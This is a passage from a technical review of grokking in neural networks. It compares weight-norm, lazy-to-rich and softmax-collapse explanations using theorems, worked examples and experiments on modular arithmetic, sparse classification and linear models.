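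### Restoring generalization without decay

If rounding stops the learning, preventing the rounding should restart it. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(z) = z + 1 for z ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − z) for z < 0

StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with a function, s, that grows much more slowly. For a score of 17, the exponential is about 24 million, while s is 18. With StableMax, a network with two hidden layers grokked on three standard tasks without regularization. One was modular addition with 40% of the pairs used for training, where the network had stayed at chance with ordinary softmax. The weight norm increased substantially during the StableMax runs.

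Besides preventing rounding, StableMax has a gradient that fades much more slowly than that of cross-entropy as the scores grow, which could help a network learn even with perfect numerical precision. Barron and colleagues' method is a cleaner test because it leaves the loss mathematically unchanged and only avoids the step that loses e^(−m) by adding it to 1. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, without decay, networks with the standard and corrected calculations did equally well until test accuracy reached 61%. The standard calculation then hit the 32-bit limit, the training loss spiked, and test accuracy fell to 23%. With the corrected calculation, test accuracy kept rising, to 85%. This confirms that rounding causes the damage, but these networks were already generalizing when they reached the limit, so the experiment does not show that accurate gradients alone can raise a network's test accuracy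 above chance.

Prieto and colleagues also attacked the first step, the growth of the scores. Let g be the gradient of the loss. Their optimizer, ⊥Grad, removes the part of g that points along the weight vector:

w → w − η[g − (w · g/‖w‖²) w]

Combined with plain gradient descent, ⊥Grad brought a transformer to 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without the usual period of overfitting. On modular addition, a network trained with ⊥Grad also generalized sooner than one trained with the best weight decay found.

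Under plain gradient descent, each ⊥Grad step is perpendicular to the weights. By Pythagoras, the squared norm grows by η² times the squared length of the remaining gradient, so the norm can never fall. This is hard to reconcile with *Omnigrok*'s explanation of modular arithmetic, in which a network starts with a norm above the range that generalizes well and generalizes only after the norm shrinks. A supporter of the weight-norm account could still say that ⊥Grad works by limiting the norm's growth, as weight decay does. But the account would then claim that a growing norm is harmful, and would no longer require the norm to fall to a critical value.

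### What decay contributes

According to Prieto and colleagues, weight decay works because it shrinks the weights along the same direction in which cross-entropy enlarges them. Early in training, larger weights lower the loss by more than they raise the weight penalty, so the weights keep growing. Later the two effects balance, and only updates that change the weight vector's direction can still lower the total. Squared error doesn't need weight decay for this purpose, because scores that are too large raise the loss. Weight decay may therefore be necessary in cross-entropy training because it keeps the network learning, even if the weights don't need to reach a particular small norm.

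Barron and colleagues worked out where the balance lies for AdamW. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus a small constant ε, which prevents division by zero. While the gradient is much larger than ε, the step has about the same size however small the gradient becomes. Once the gradient falls below ε, the steps shrink too, and weight decay can match them. Since the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−m), the score gap should level off near log(1/ε). They tested this with the corrected calculation on addition modulo 31:

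| Adam's ε | Predicted gap | Final gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 17.9 | 100% |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 27.4 | 99.6% |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 36.8 | 99.0% |

The final gap doubled while test accuracy hardly changed. Without decay, the gaps rose past the predicted values, as expected. So the size at which a network settles under decay depends partly on a constant in the optimizer, which weakens the idea that this size is a critical norm set by the task. However, these gaps were measured at the end of training, and the networks may have been closer in size when they first generalized.

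In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) copied a network at different points between fitting and generalizing, briefly raised or lowered the weight decay in each copy, and then restored it. Early in that period, the changes had no consistent effect on when the network generalized. Later, while held-out accuracy was still at chance, raising the decay made generalization happen sooner and lowering it delayed generalization, with larger changes having larger effects. In the 30 undisturbed runs of their main task, the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the fit throughout the plateau. A long decline to a much smaller norm therefore cannot explain the delay in these runs, though the norm may still have some effect, since each brief change in decay also alters it slightly.

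Rounding also helps explain why some transformers grok on cross-entropy with Adam and no decay. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the scores on an example sum to zero. Softmax collapse removes the gradient for the right answer's score and leaves the others. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *Grokking or Glitching?* that the resulting imbalance makes the average output weights and the average features reinforce each other, so both grow exponentially. Eventually the score gap on some examples falls back below the rounding limit and their gradients return. By then Adam has adapted to tiny gradients, so it takes a step about 50 times larger than the one before, and the training loss spikes. These spikes are the slingshots that some researchers regard as a hidden regularizer. On modular division, each spike came with a jump in test accuracy, and calculating only the loss in 64-bit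 arithmetic removed the spikes.

Slingshots are therefore a poor substitute for weight decay in the weight-norm account, because the norm grows rapidly before each spike and does not drop back afterwards. Barron and colleagues suggest that slingshots help only in networks that have no decay and apply layer normalization before the output. In those networks, larger weights leave the scores unchanged but reduce the effective learning rate. In their network without normalization or decay, a single spike caused the fall from 61% to 23%.

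Softmax collapse cannot be the only obstacle. Prieto and colleagues report that, without weight decay, networks with more than one hidden layer also failed to generalize when trained on squared error, which involves no softmax. In those networks, and in networks trained on cross-entropy without regularization, changing the output multiplier changed when the network fit the training data but never produced grokking. This is a problem for the lazy-to-rich account, because a small enough multiplier should have made training rich. Prieto and colleagues accept that laziness explains much of why larger weights delay generalization, but argue that it does not explain why a network needs regularization to stop being lazy.

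Rounding does not always hinder grokking. At the largest norm tested in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, a network grokked after about 25,000 steps in 32-bit arithmetic but not within 60,000 steps in 64-bit arithmetic.

### Growth without limit in exact arithmetic

With perfect precision, a homogeneous network trained on cross-entropy without decay would never stop growing. For a network of degree L, gradient descent with very small steps changes the squared norm at the rate

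d‖w‖²/dt = 2L Σ (z_right − z̄)

The sum runs over the training examples, and z̄ is the average score on an example, weighted by the probabilities the network assigns to the answers. Once the right answer has the highest score on every example, every term is positive and the norm can only rise. With cross-entropy, unlike squared error, this growth has no end point, because the loss reaches zero only if the gaps between the right answer's score and the others become infinite.

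As the weights grow, their direction keeps changing in a way that favours a large margin. Suppose two training examples have margins of 1 and 1.1. Each example's score gap is its margin multiplied by ‖w‖^L, and its contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−gap). If ‖w‖^L is 10, the first example contributes about 2.7 times as much as the second, and if ‖w‖^L is 100, it contributes about 22,000 times as much. The examples with the smallest margin come to dominate the gradient, so training turns the weights to raise that margin. Lyu and colleagues cite proofs that the direction converges to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, though the margin there need not be the largest available.

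This growth can also end lazy training. For example, suppose a model's score gap is uv − s², where the weights u and v both start at s. The gap starts at zero, and for it to reach m, each weight must grow by a fraction √(1 + m/s²) − 1 of its starting value.

| Starting weights | Growth at a gap of 1 | Growth at a gap of 16.6 | Growth at a gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = v = 1 | 41% | 320% | 905% |
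| u = v = 10 | 0.5% | 8% | 41% |

A network with large initial weights is lazy when it first fits the data, but cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gaps between the network's outputs widen, so training continues and its features must eventually change. Its weights are then larger than at the start, so we can't infer from a large final norm that the network is still lazy. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the gradient of the larger network in the table becomes zero when its weights have grown by only 8%. Rounding error can therefore stop training while a network is still lazy, and the larger its initial weights, the lazier it is when training stops.

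Besides being limited by precision, plain gradient descent slows down because its gradient shrinks exponentially as the gap widens. In the larger network, reaching a gap of 1 takes about 0.01 units of time (steps multiplied by the learning rate), and reaching a gap of 100 takes about 10⁴¹. Prieto and colleagues found that under plain gradient descent many updates became too small to change the stored weights. Adam avoids most of this slowdown by rescaling the gradient, so it reaches the rounding limit within an ordinary run.

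Lyu and colleagues tested the prediction that a network trained without weight decay eventually generalizes. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 rectified linear units on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the pairs and full-batch gradient descent. To offset the shrinking gradient, they divided the learning rate by the current loss. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Test accuracy then rose from about 0% to 100% as training time, measured by the sum of the learning rates, went from 10^100 to 10^10,000.

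If the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to this time, the score gap must have grown about a hundredfold while the network learned to generalize. The network has degree 2, so its norm would have grown up to tenfold, depending on how much the margin improved. An excessively large norm does not easily explain this run, since the norm was smaller when the network generalized poorly. The result fits a slow departure from lazy training, but the change was gradual even on a logarithmic time scale. In the same network trained with a fixed learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of only 0.0001, test accuracy jumped sharply after about 10 million steps.

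## Large initial weights with small weight decay: a case settled by proof

Lyu and colleagues found that weak weight decay made a modular addition network generalize abruptly instead of gradually. Their main theorem explains such jumps in a broad class of networks that start with large weights and train with weak decay. In these networks, the falling weight norm determines when lazy training ends.

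### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the network is homogeneous of degree L and that its output depends smoothly on its weights. Smoothness excludes rectified linear units, though Lyu and colleagues think the proof could be extended to them. The initial weights are αq, where q is a fixed vector and α is the initialization scale (in earlier sections, α was the output multiplier). At the start, the network must output zero for every input. The weight decay λ shrinks as a power of α, so a scale of 100 might go with a decay of 0.001, and a scale of 10,000 with 0.000001. Training follows gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The initial features must be varied enough for a lazy network to fit the training data.

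The main result covers two-class classification with a loss that behaves like cross-entropy once the model's answers are right. A parallel result covers squared error.

### How the norm can fall while training stays lazy

Proofs of lazy training usually show that the weights barely move. That is false here, because decay shrinks the weights many times over. Lyu and colleagues instead show that the weights barely change direction. Let s = αe^(−λt), the scale the weights would have at time t if decay acted alone, and write the actual weights as s(q + δ), so that δ measures how far they have turned. Because the network is homogeneous and its initial output is zero,

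f(w, x) = s^L f(q + δ, x) ≈ s^L ∇f(q, x) · δ

If the gradient has a length of about 1, an output of 1 requires a δ of about 1/s^L. Take L = 2 and α = 100. At the start, δ only has to be about 0.0001. After decay has removed 90% of the norm, s is 10 and δ has to be about 0.01, which is still small. When s reaches 1, δ would have to be about 1, and the linear approximation fails. This happens at

t = (ln α)/λ

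which is about 4,605 for λ = 0.001.

For large α and any constant c between 0 and 1, the theorem shows that at time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ the network classifies like the fixed-feature model that separates the training examples by the widest margin. At some time between (ln α)/λ and (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, its weights point close to a direction that meets the first-order conditions for the widest margin the whole network can achieve. Because c can be arbitrarily small, the switch takes up a vanishing share of the delay as α grows. With squared error, the network switches from the smallest-norm fit with fixed features to weights that meet the first-order conditions for the smallest norm among all perfect fits.

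The first phase is lazy in a slightly unusual sense, because the NTK shrinks while its entries stay in nearly the same proportions to one another. Those proportions determine which function the network fits. The output's gradient shrinks in proportion to s^(L−1), so in the example the NTK falls by a factor of 10,000 before the switch.

The switching time has the same form as *Omnigrok*'s delay formula, but the critical norm in the theorem is the norm below which the network cannot fit its labels without greatly changing the direction of its weights, whereas *Omnigrok*'s marks the range where solutions generalize. For squared error, the theorem's critical norm is a constant that depends on the network and the labels. For classification, it is of order (log 1/λ)^(1/L), because with weaker decay the network settles at larger score gaps, which require larger weights. With L = 2, lowering the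 decay from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ raises the critical norm by about 40%. Truong and colleagues found a similar trend, with networks generalizing at larger norms under weaker decay, although the theorem does not cover their experiments.

A large raw norm is not essential either. An output multiplier m acts like scaling the weights by m^(1/L), so a network with ordinary initial weights and a large multiplier goes through the same two phases, but leaves the lazy phase at a much smaller raw norm.

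Researchers disagree about how to classify this result. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists weight-norm dynamics, the lazy-to-rich transition, and Lyu and colleagues' change from early to late bias as three separate explanations, but Lyu and colleagues regard Kumar and colleagues' work as consistent with theirs. Under the theorem's assumptions, the explanations describe the same training run. The norm matters in that run because it controls how lazy the training is, and weight decay determines how fast the transition happens.

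### A network small enough to solve

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a network that Woodworth and colleagues had also studied. Its output is

f(x) = Σ (uₖ² − vₖ²) xₖ

where uₖ and vₖ are the weights for input k. The output is always a linear function of x, with coefficients βₖ = uₖ² − vₖ². But it is quadratic in the weights, so the NTK can change.

With two inputs, one can calculate the whole training run. Suppose the network trains with squared error on one example, x = (1, 0.5) with label 1. The correct coefficients are (1, 0), so the second input is irrelevant. Of the many coefficient pairs that fit the example, lazy training finds the one with the smallest Euclidean length, (0.8, 0.4). The smallest network weights that fit the example instead give the correct coefficients, (1, 0).

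All four weights start at α. Decay shrinks them at the same rate, and whenever the loss gradient multiplies uₖ by some factor, it divides vₖ by the same factor. The product uₖvₖ therefore always equals s². This equation and the condition that the network fits its example determine the weights at every later time, up to an error of order λ. The table uses α = 100 and λ = 0.001, and its last column assumes that new inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

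| Time | s | Weight norm | Coefficients | Expected squared error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after the fit | 100 | 200 | 0.800, 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 2,303 | 10 | 20.0 | 0.800, 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 4,145 | 1.58 | 3.18 | 0.801, 0.399 | 0.199 |
| 4,605 | 1 | 2.05 | 0.803, 0.394 | 0.194 |
| 5,756 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.869, 0.263 | 0.086 |
| 6,908 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.952, 0.097 | 0.012 |
| 9,210 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.995, 0.010 | 0.0001 |

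The fall in the norm sets the time of generalization, but most of that fall happens before the error on new inputs drops much. By time 4,605, the norm has fallen by 99% and the error by only 3%. Almost all the remaining error then disappears while the norm halves.

The switch is not very sharp in this run. Most of the improvement happens within about 2/λ after s reaches 1, whatever α is, while the wait before it grows with ln α. At α = 100 the wait is only about twice as long as the improvement. The sharp jump in the theorem appears at much larger α.

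Each row of the table also gives the coefficients that training without decay would reach if all four weights started at s. Waiting under decay therefore has the same effect on the solution as starting with smaller weights. Boursier and colleagues remark that a similar network could also reach its final solution without decay, by starting from much smaller weights and training for longer. In this model, the two accounts are as close to identical as they can be, because s determines both how far the norm has fallen and how lazily the network fits its data.

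### Three experiments

The modular addition run with decay used a learning rate η of 0.002 and a weight decay λ of 0.0001, so decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of e every 1/(ηλ) = 5 million steps. The jump came at about 10 million steps, when decay alone would have cut the weights to roughly 14% of their initial size.

Lyu and colleagues then enlarged the initial weights by factors of up to 100, with the output layer set to zero. Larger weights delayed the jump, as the theorem predicts. By its formula, a factor of 100 should add about 23 million steps. Because the output layer starts at zero, the hidden layer has no gradient at first, so lazy training here amounts to fitting a linear output layer on random hidden units. Stronger weight decay made the jump come earlier, but beyond a fairly small value it also ruined the fit to the training data. These runs support the trends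 in the theorem more than its exact formula, since the network's rectified linear units are not smooth and the standard initial weights are not especially large.

The second experiment used the network with coefficients uₖ² − vₖ² and 100,000 inputs, each 1 or −1, of which only three determined the label. Lyu and colleagues trained it on 256 examples with a weight decay of 0.001. The network quickly fitted the examples but generalized badly, and much later its test accuracy jumped to 100%. In the lazy phase, the network maximizes the margin relative to the Euclidean length of its coefficients, which spreads them over many inputs. Later it tends toward a large margin relative to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which concentrates them on a few inputs.

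Lyu and colleagues' bounds may explain why 256 examples are enough for the late solution but too few for the early one. If k of d inputs matter, the number of examples needed grows like kd for the early solution and like k² log d for the late one. Here these expressions come to 300,000 and about 100, ignoring constants. With constants included, the bound on the late solution's error at 256 examples exceeds 100%, so the evidence that this solution generalizes comes from the run itself.

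The term "large" initial weights can also be misleading in this experiment. The initial norm was 128, but across 200,000 weights that is only about 0.29 per weight. Training was lazy because the fit was spread over so many coefficients that each had to change very little. The formula (ln α)/λ would give a negative time for α = 0.29. It describes how the delay grows with α, and needs further constants to give the length of a particular run.

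In the third experiment, a network saw 5% of the entries in a 97 × 97 multiplication table, scaled so that every entry was below 1, and had to fill in the rest. It represented the table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are square matrices of weights. Lyu and colleagues proved that if U and V start as large multiples of the identity matrix, the network fits the known entries in the lazy phase and fills every other entry with zero. Small weights in U and V correspond to a small nuclear norm for the table, which favours low rank, and a multiplication table has rank one. With an initialization scale of 10, the network fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, but its test loss did not drop sharply until about a million steps. The formula gives about 230,000 steps, which is too low by a factor of roughly four.

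### Misgrokking

Lyu and colleagues also produced the reverse effect, which they call misgrokking. They generated two groups of points separated by a wide gap along a random direction, and trained the network with coefficients uₖ² − vₖ² on 32 of the points. The network soon reached 100% accuracy on training and test data. Much later, test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, about chance, although the network still fitted its training data.

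The cause is again the switch from the early solution to the late one. The right answer here is a random direction, which depends on all the inputs, so the early solution, which spreads its coefficients widely, comes close to it. The late solution relies on a few inputs and is no longer close to the right answer.

This result is hard to reconcile with *Omnigrok*, which predicts that a network with excessively large weights generalizes badly until its norm falls. Here the network generalized while its norm was large and failed to generalize once the norm was small. One could defend the account by saying that the good range of norms is higher for this task, but only if that range can be located without using test results.

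The lazy-to-rich account explains the early phase better, because it predicts immediate generalization when the initial features suit the task. It does not predict the later collapse. Leaving the lazy regime helps only if the new solution suits the task better than the lazy one, which a change in features does not guarantee. Misgrokking therefore limits both accounts in the same way. In this setting, they can explain when the network's predictions change, but determining whether the change is an improvement also requires comparing the two solutions with the task.

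The comparison can depend on exactly which norm training minimizes. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) proves, for regression with many inputs, that a small change in this norm can determine whether the model generalizes, even though it fits the training data exactly either way. The Euclidean norm of the weights also corresponds to different measures of the function in different networks, such as a sum of absolute values in one of Lyu and colleagues' networks and a nuclear norm in another.

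A small example on Lyu and colleagues' conference poster unintentionally illustrates the same point. The poster shows a 3 × 3 multiplication table with only the entries 1, 3 and 6 known, and presents the full table as the completion with the smallest nuclear norm. But changing the missing corner entry from 9 to 8 lowers the nuclear norm from 14 to about 13.7, so minimizing the norm gives the wrong answer on a table this small.

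### Drifting along the set of solutions

Lyu and colleagues' theorem describes the network before and after the switch, but not the path in between. Boursier and colleagues describe that path without assuming homogeneity or large initial weights. They do assume that training without decay would settle at finite weights, and that the points near those weights where the loss gradient is zero form a smooth surface. The loss must also curve upwards in every direction that leaves the surface.

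When the decay λ is very small, training first leads to this surface, and over times of order 1/λ the weights then drift along it according to

dw/dτ = −P(w) w, with τ = λt

where P(w) keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the surface. Decay pulls the weights straight towards zero, and the loss gradient cancels whatever part of that pull would spoil the fit. The weights are left moving in the direction that lowers their norm fastest while preserving the fit. *The Geometry of Grokking* arrives at the same rule. In its model with three weights and one training example, the weights moved directly to the smallest-norm solution from every starting point.

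The rule also shows why the norm can fall more slowly than it would under decay alone. The squared norm changes at the rate −2λ‖P(w)w‖², compared with −2λ‖w‖² for unopposed decay. While the weights are very large, most of their length is unnecessary for the fit, so the two rates nearly agree. Near the end, most of the remaining length is needed for the fit, so the norm falls much more slowly than under unopposed decay. In the two-input example, unopposed decay would cut the norm by 90% between times 6,908 and 9,210, but the norm falls by only about 2%.

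Boursier and colleagues stress that this result concerns optimization. It does not imply that the test loss falls during the drift, so it is compatible with misgrokking. The theorem also does not cover classification when the network can separate the classes perfectly, because without decay the weights would then grow forever. The surface is not smooth at some of the most interesting points, such as sparse solutions and low-rank matrices, so the theorem can describe a drift towards those points but does not prove that the weights reach them.

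The paper also says that, as far as its authors know, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. The networks in Kumar and colleagues' squared-error runs had not yet fitted their data exactly when the delay began, so the grokking seen there without weight decay may not contradict this claim.

### Whether the start has to be lazy

Several of Boursier and colleagues' experiments resemble those of Lyu and colleagues. In one, a network with 100 rectified linear units learned a curve from 10 points, with an initial weight variance of 4 and a weight decay of 0.001. By time 1 it fitted the points but predicted the rest of the curve poorly. By about time 100,000 it had drifted to a much smaller norm and followed the true curve closely. Another network learned a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three from half its entries. It first fitted the given entries with a matrix that had many large singular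 values, and all but three of these decayed towards zero during the drift.

Neither run rules out a lazy start, but the theorem does not require one, and the two-input network shows that late improvement is possible without one. If all four weights start at 0.32 instead of 100, the network must roughly triple one of them, to 0.94, before it fits the example, so its features change a great deal. Once it fits, its expected error is 0.086, as in the corresponding row of the table. Decay removes nearly all of that error over the next few multiples of 1/λ.

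The initialization still affects how much the network can improve later. Once the network fits the training data, a lazy initialization leaves a test error of 0.2, an initialization at 0.32 leaves less than half of that, and one at 0.01 leaves almost none. A large delayed improvement requires a poor first solution, and lazy training is one common way to produce it.

Boursier and colleagues' experiment with a similar network may be an example of a less lazy start. The network learned a wave with three components, out of 61 possible, from 12 points. Its weights began with a typical size of 0.32, close to the 0.29 in Lyu and colleagues' sparse classification run. But it had only 61 coefficients, compared with 100,000 in that run, so each had to change far more to fit the data. The network fitted the points by time 100, generalized badly for a long time, and had found the right components by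 about time 100,000. Without a measurement of the NTK during the fit, we can't say exactly how lazy the start was.

When weight decay is weak and the network fits the training data exactly, the drift towards smaller norm is the more general description, and the switch from lazy to rich training is an important special case of it. This favours only the version of the weight-norm account that drops the idea of a special range of norms.

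Label noise can also drive the drift, without weight decay. Lyu and colleagues restate a theorem about the network with coefficients uₖ² − vₖ², trained with squared error on one example at a time, with random noise added to each label. When there are fewer examples than inputs, but enough to find a sparse answer, the network first reaches a solution that fits the noise-free training data but generalizes badly. Over a number of steps proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate, the noise then moves the network along the set of solutions to flatter ones, and its test loss approaches zero. For the random inputs in this theorem, the average curvature of the loss at a perfect fit is roughly proportional to the squared weight norm. Moving to flatter solutions therefore tends to shrink the weights too, even though nothing in the training rule shrinks them directly.

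## Delayed generalization in linear models, whose features cannot change

Shrinking the weights ended lazy training in Lyu and colleagues' networks, but a linear model cannot leave the lazy regime. Its output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of features, so its gradient with respect to the weights is always φ(x) and its NTK, φ(x) · φ(x′), stays constant. If such a model generalizes long after fitting its training data, feature learning cannot be the reason.

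### A model with two weights

Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose the right answer is always x₁. Train the model with squared error on one example, x = (1, 0) with label 1, starting from w = (0, 10) with a weight decay of 0.01. In the limit of small steps,

dw₁/dt = (1 − w₁) − 0.01w₁ and dw₂/dt = −0.01w₂

The first weight comes within 1% of its final value, 0.99, in about five time units. The second weight gets no gradient from the loss, because the second input is zero in the training example. Only decay changes it, so it equals 10e^(−0.01t) and takes ln(100)/0.01 ≈ 460 time units to fall below 0.1. The values in the last column of the table hold if new inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

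| Time | w₁ | w₂ | Weight norm | Squared error on the training example | Expected squared error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 101 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 9.51 | 9.56 | 0.0003 | 90.5 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 3.68 | 3.81 | 0.0001 | 13.5 |
| 230 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |
| 460 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The norm falls as the model generalizes, but the total norm does not determine when that happens. If the weights start at (10, 0), the norm is also 10, yet the model generalizes as soon as it fits. If the weights start at (0, 10), the right answer is 20x₁ and the label is 20, the norm rises from 10 to about 22 during the fit and ends at 19.8. The model then generalizes at about twice its initial norm, and w₂ still takes 460 time units to fall below 0.1. A third weight, on an input that is always zero, could start at 1,000 and dominate the norm without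 affecting any prediction.

*The Geometry of Grokking* also has a two-weight version of its addition model, trained on 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at (−1, 1), fit the example at about (0, 2), and drift under weight decay to the correct values, about (1, 1). Their norm goes from 1.4 to 2 and back to 1.4, so the model groks even though its norm is the same at the start as when it generalizes. The difference between the two weights explains the delay better than the norm does. The training example doesn't constrain that difference, which stays near 2 during the fit and then shrinks to zero.

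The weight vector of any linear model is the sum of a part in the span of the training examples' feature vectors and a part perpendicular to all of them. Changing the perpendicular part, called the unconstrained or null-space part, doesn't affect any training output, so the gradient of the training loss never changes it. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) divides this part further into directions that change predictions on new inputs and directions that change no predictions.

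Kim tested the division on a model with 60 weights and 8 training examples. The examples constrained 8 directions, another 12 affected only predictions on new inputs, and the remaining 40 affected nothing. Long after the model had fit the examples, Kim multiplied the part of the weights in the 12 directions by a constant and resumed training. The training outputs did not change, but the time this part took to shrink to a given size increased by about 480 steps for each unit of the constant's natural logarithm. Multiplying by ten therefore added about 1,100 steps. Moving the weights in the other 40 directions changed neither the training outputs nor the predictions on new inputs.

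Kumar and colleagues hold that the weight norm matters only because it determines how lazy training is. These linear models are an exception, since all of them are perfectly lazy, yet the size of some of their weights still determines how long generalization is delayed.

### A proof for ridge regression

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights, also called weight decay. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that it can grok when trained by gradient descent. Their model has more features than training examples and starts from random weights, and the target is a linear function of the same features. If the decay is weak enough and there are enough examples and features, then with high probability the training error soon becomes small, while the test error stays large for much longer before it also becomes small. Weakening the decay can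 make this delay arbitrarily long, because their bound on the time to generalize is inversely proportional to the decay, while their bound on the time to fit does not depend on it. Larger initial weights lengthen the delay only logarithmically.

Earlier proofs covered less. Xu and colleagues point out that Lyu and colleagues' theorem does not by itself establish grokking, and that it guarantees only a late solution that meets first-order conditions, which need not be the best one. Boursier and colleagues do not prove that the early solution generalizes badly and the late one well. Xu and colleagues leave open whether all three stages of grokking can be proved for a network that moves from lazy to rich training.

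In their main experiment, the model had 1,000 inputs and 100 training examples, with a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Their bounds imply that this model fits the training data within about 1,500 steps and generalizes no earlier than about step 12,000. But a model that always answered zero would also have counted as generalizing, because the right answers had a mean square of only 0.001 and the threshold for test error was 0.01. The initial weights had a norm of about 32, compared with 1 for the correct weights, so late generalization in this run mostly meant that the model stopped giving large random answers. The theorem also covers harder tasks, such as those where a few features carry most of the variance and the right answer depends on them.

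### Removing the penalty, and Gaussian processes

Without weight decay, the delay should be infinite in a model like the two-weight one. Miller and colleagues trained a linear model with four weights to tell whether x was positive, using two training points and the inputs x, x², x³ and sin(100x). The weight on x started at 0.0005 and each of the others at 0.9. Test accuracy was well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000, but had nearly caught up by epoch 2,000 as the weights on the other three inputs shrank. Without the penalty on the weights, the model did not grok in a million epochs. The researchers concede that grokking required a very specific setup, including initial weights that strongly favoured the wrong inputs.

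Miller and colleagues also found grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict the answer for a new example from the training examples that a kernel rates as similar to it. Training adjusted the kernel, however, so the features were not fixed. In one task, only three of the 40 inputs determined the label. The kernel has a length scale for each input, and a long one makes the model insensitive to that input. During training, the length scales of the three useful inputs fell and those of the other 37 rose. This is a simple kind of feature learning, so these runs do not separate the two accounts. Grokking disappeared when the complexity penalty was removed from training, but that penalty depends on the kernel as well as on the fit, so a Gaussian process has no close equivalent of a shrinking weight norm.

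### Linear models that grok without weight decay

Weight decay is necessary only if the training data leave some relevant direction completely unconstrained. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) solves a linear model trained on random inputs without weight decay. With more examples than input dimensions, the data constrain every direction, but some only weakly. At 0.9 input dimensions per example, the variance of the training inputs in the weakest direction is only about 0.3% of its value in a very large sample. A weight error in that direction barely affects the training loss, so gradient descent corrects it slowly, but it raises the loss on new inputs as much as an equal error in any other direction.

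By their equations, with 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.01, training accuracy reaches 95% after about 2,400 steps and test accuracy reaches 95% after about 23,000. Neither the lazy-to-rich account nor the weight-norm account explains this delay. The features are fixed, and the weight norm ends about where it began because the initial weights and the correct weights are about the same size. By the same equations, the norm rises by about 2% during the delay.

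The delay depends partly on how accuracy is measured, though. An answer counts as correct if its squared error is below 0.001. When the model reaches 95% training accuracy, its test loss has already fallen by about 98%, but only about 17% of its test answers count as correct. Levi and colleagues conclude that the late rise in accuracy is an artifact of the definition of accuracy and does not reflect a change in what the model has learned.

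With more inputs than examples, the data leave some directions fully unconstrained, and without decay the test loss stops falling. At 1.5 inputs per example, it levels off at a third of its initial value, and by their formula decay lowers it only to a sixth. Decay removes the model's random initial weights in the unconstrained directions, but it cannot supply the correct weights, which the data do not determine. The two-weight model generalizes fully only because the correct value of w₂ is zero. If the right answer were x₁ + 10x₂, the model would generalize at once and decay would then undo that generalization, as in Lyu and colleagues' misgrokking.

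*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* gives precise conditions for grokking without decay, in a model that looks linear but is not linear in its weights. Its output is

f = uv x₁ + w · z

The input x₁ is εy, where y is the label (1 or −1) and ε is small, so x₁ determines the label exactly but faintly. The d inputs in z are random noise unrelated to the label. When d is slightly smaller than the number of examples n, the weights w quickly fit most of the training labels using the noise. The remaining error then slowly raises uv, over a time proportional to 1/(2ε(1 − d/n)). With n = 400, d = 360, ε = 0.01 and u = v = 1 at the start, the paper's formula predicts that test accuracy reaches 95% after about 3,100 time units. The time needed to fit the training labels with the noise does not grow as ε shrinks.

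This model's features change during training. Its NTK is z · z′ + (u² + v²)x₁x₁′, and the second term grows about 80-fold before the model reaches 95% accuracy. The total weight norm rises about fourfold over the same period. The paper compares the two phases with the lazy-to-rich transition but does not equate them. Still, the model fits its training data with features that barely change and generalizes once a better feature has grown, which is close to what Kumar and colleagues describe.

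In this example, a faint signal delays generalization, and feature learning shortens the delay. If a single weight c replaces the product uv, the model becomes linear and its kernel constant. The error then raises the coefficient of x₁ at a rate proportional to ε² instead of ε. The linear model still groks, but by the same calculation it takes about 177,000 time units to generalize, 57 times as long as the original model.

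### Whether this is the same phenomenon

A defender of the lazy-to-rich account can reply that linear models show a different phenomenon with the same accuracy curve. This reply has considerable merit. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a model that had learned nothing would have counted as generalizing, and in Levi and colleagues' model, most of the improvement came before the apparent jump. A transformer that groks modular addition changes much more, because it learns a method for adding numbers it has not seen together. *Statistical Vignettes* also cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues that establishes limits on what fixed-kernel models can learn about modular addition. If the initial features cannot express the rule from the available data, shrinking the unconstrained weights will not produce it.

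The timing of generalization can depend on learning rate and weight decay in the same way in fixed-feature models and in networks that learn features, as Pracher and colleagues note, so it does not settle the matter. Defining grokking as the late learning of features does not help either, because it makes the lazy-to-rich account true by definition. If grokking is a long delay between fitting and generalizing, then linear models grok, and a transition to rich training is not necessary. This is no reason to think that the transition is unimportant in modular addition. For the weight-norm account, linear models provide a more precise quantity to measure in modular addition, the unconstrained part of the norm.

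### Measuring the unconstrained part in nonlinear networks

In a nonlinear network, moving the weights slightly in certain directions leaves all the training outputs unchanged to first order. But these directions depend on the current weights and change as the features change.

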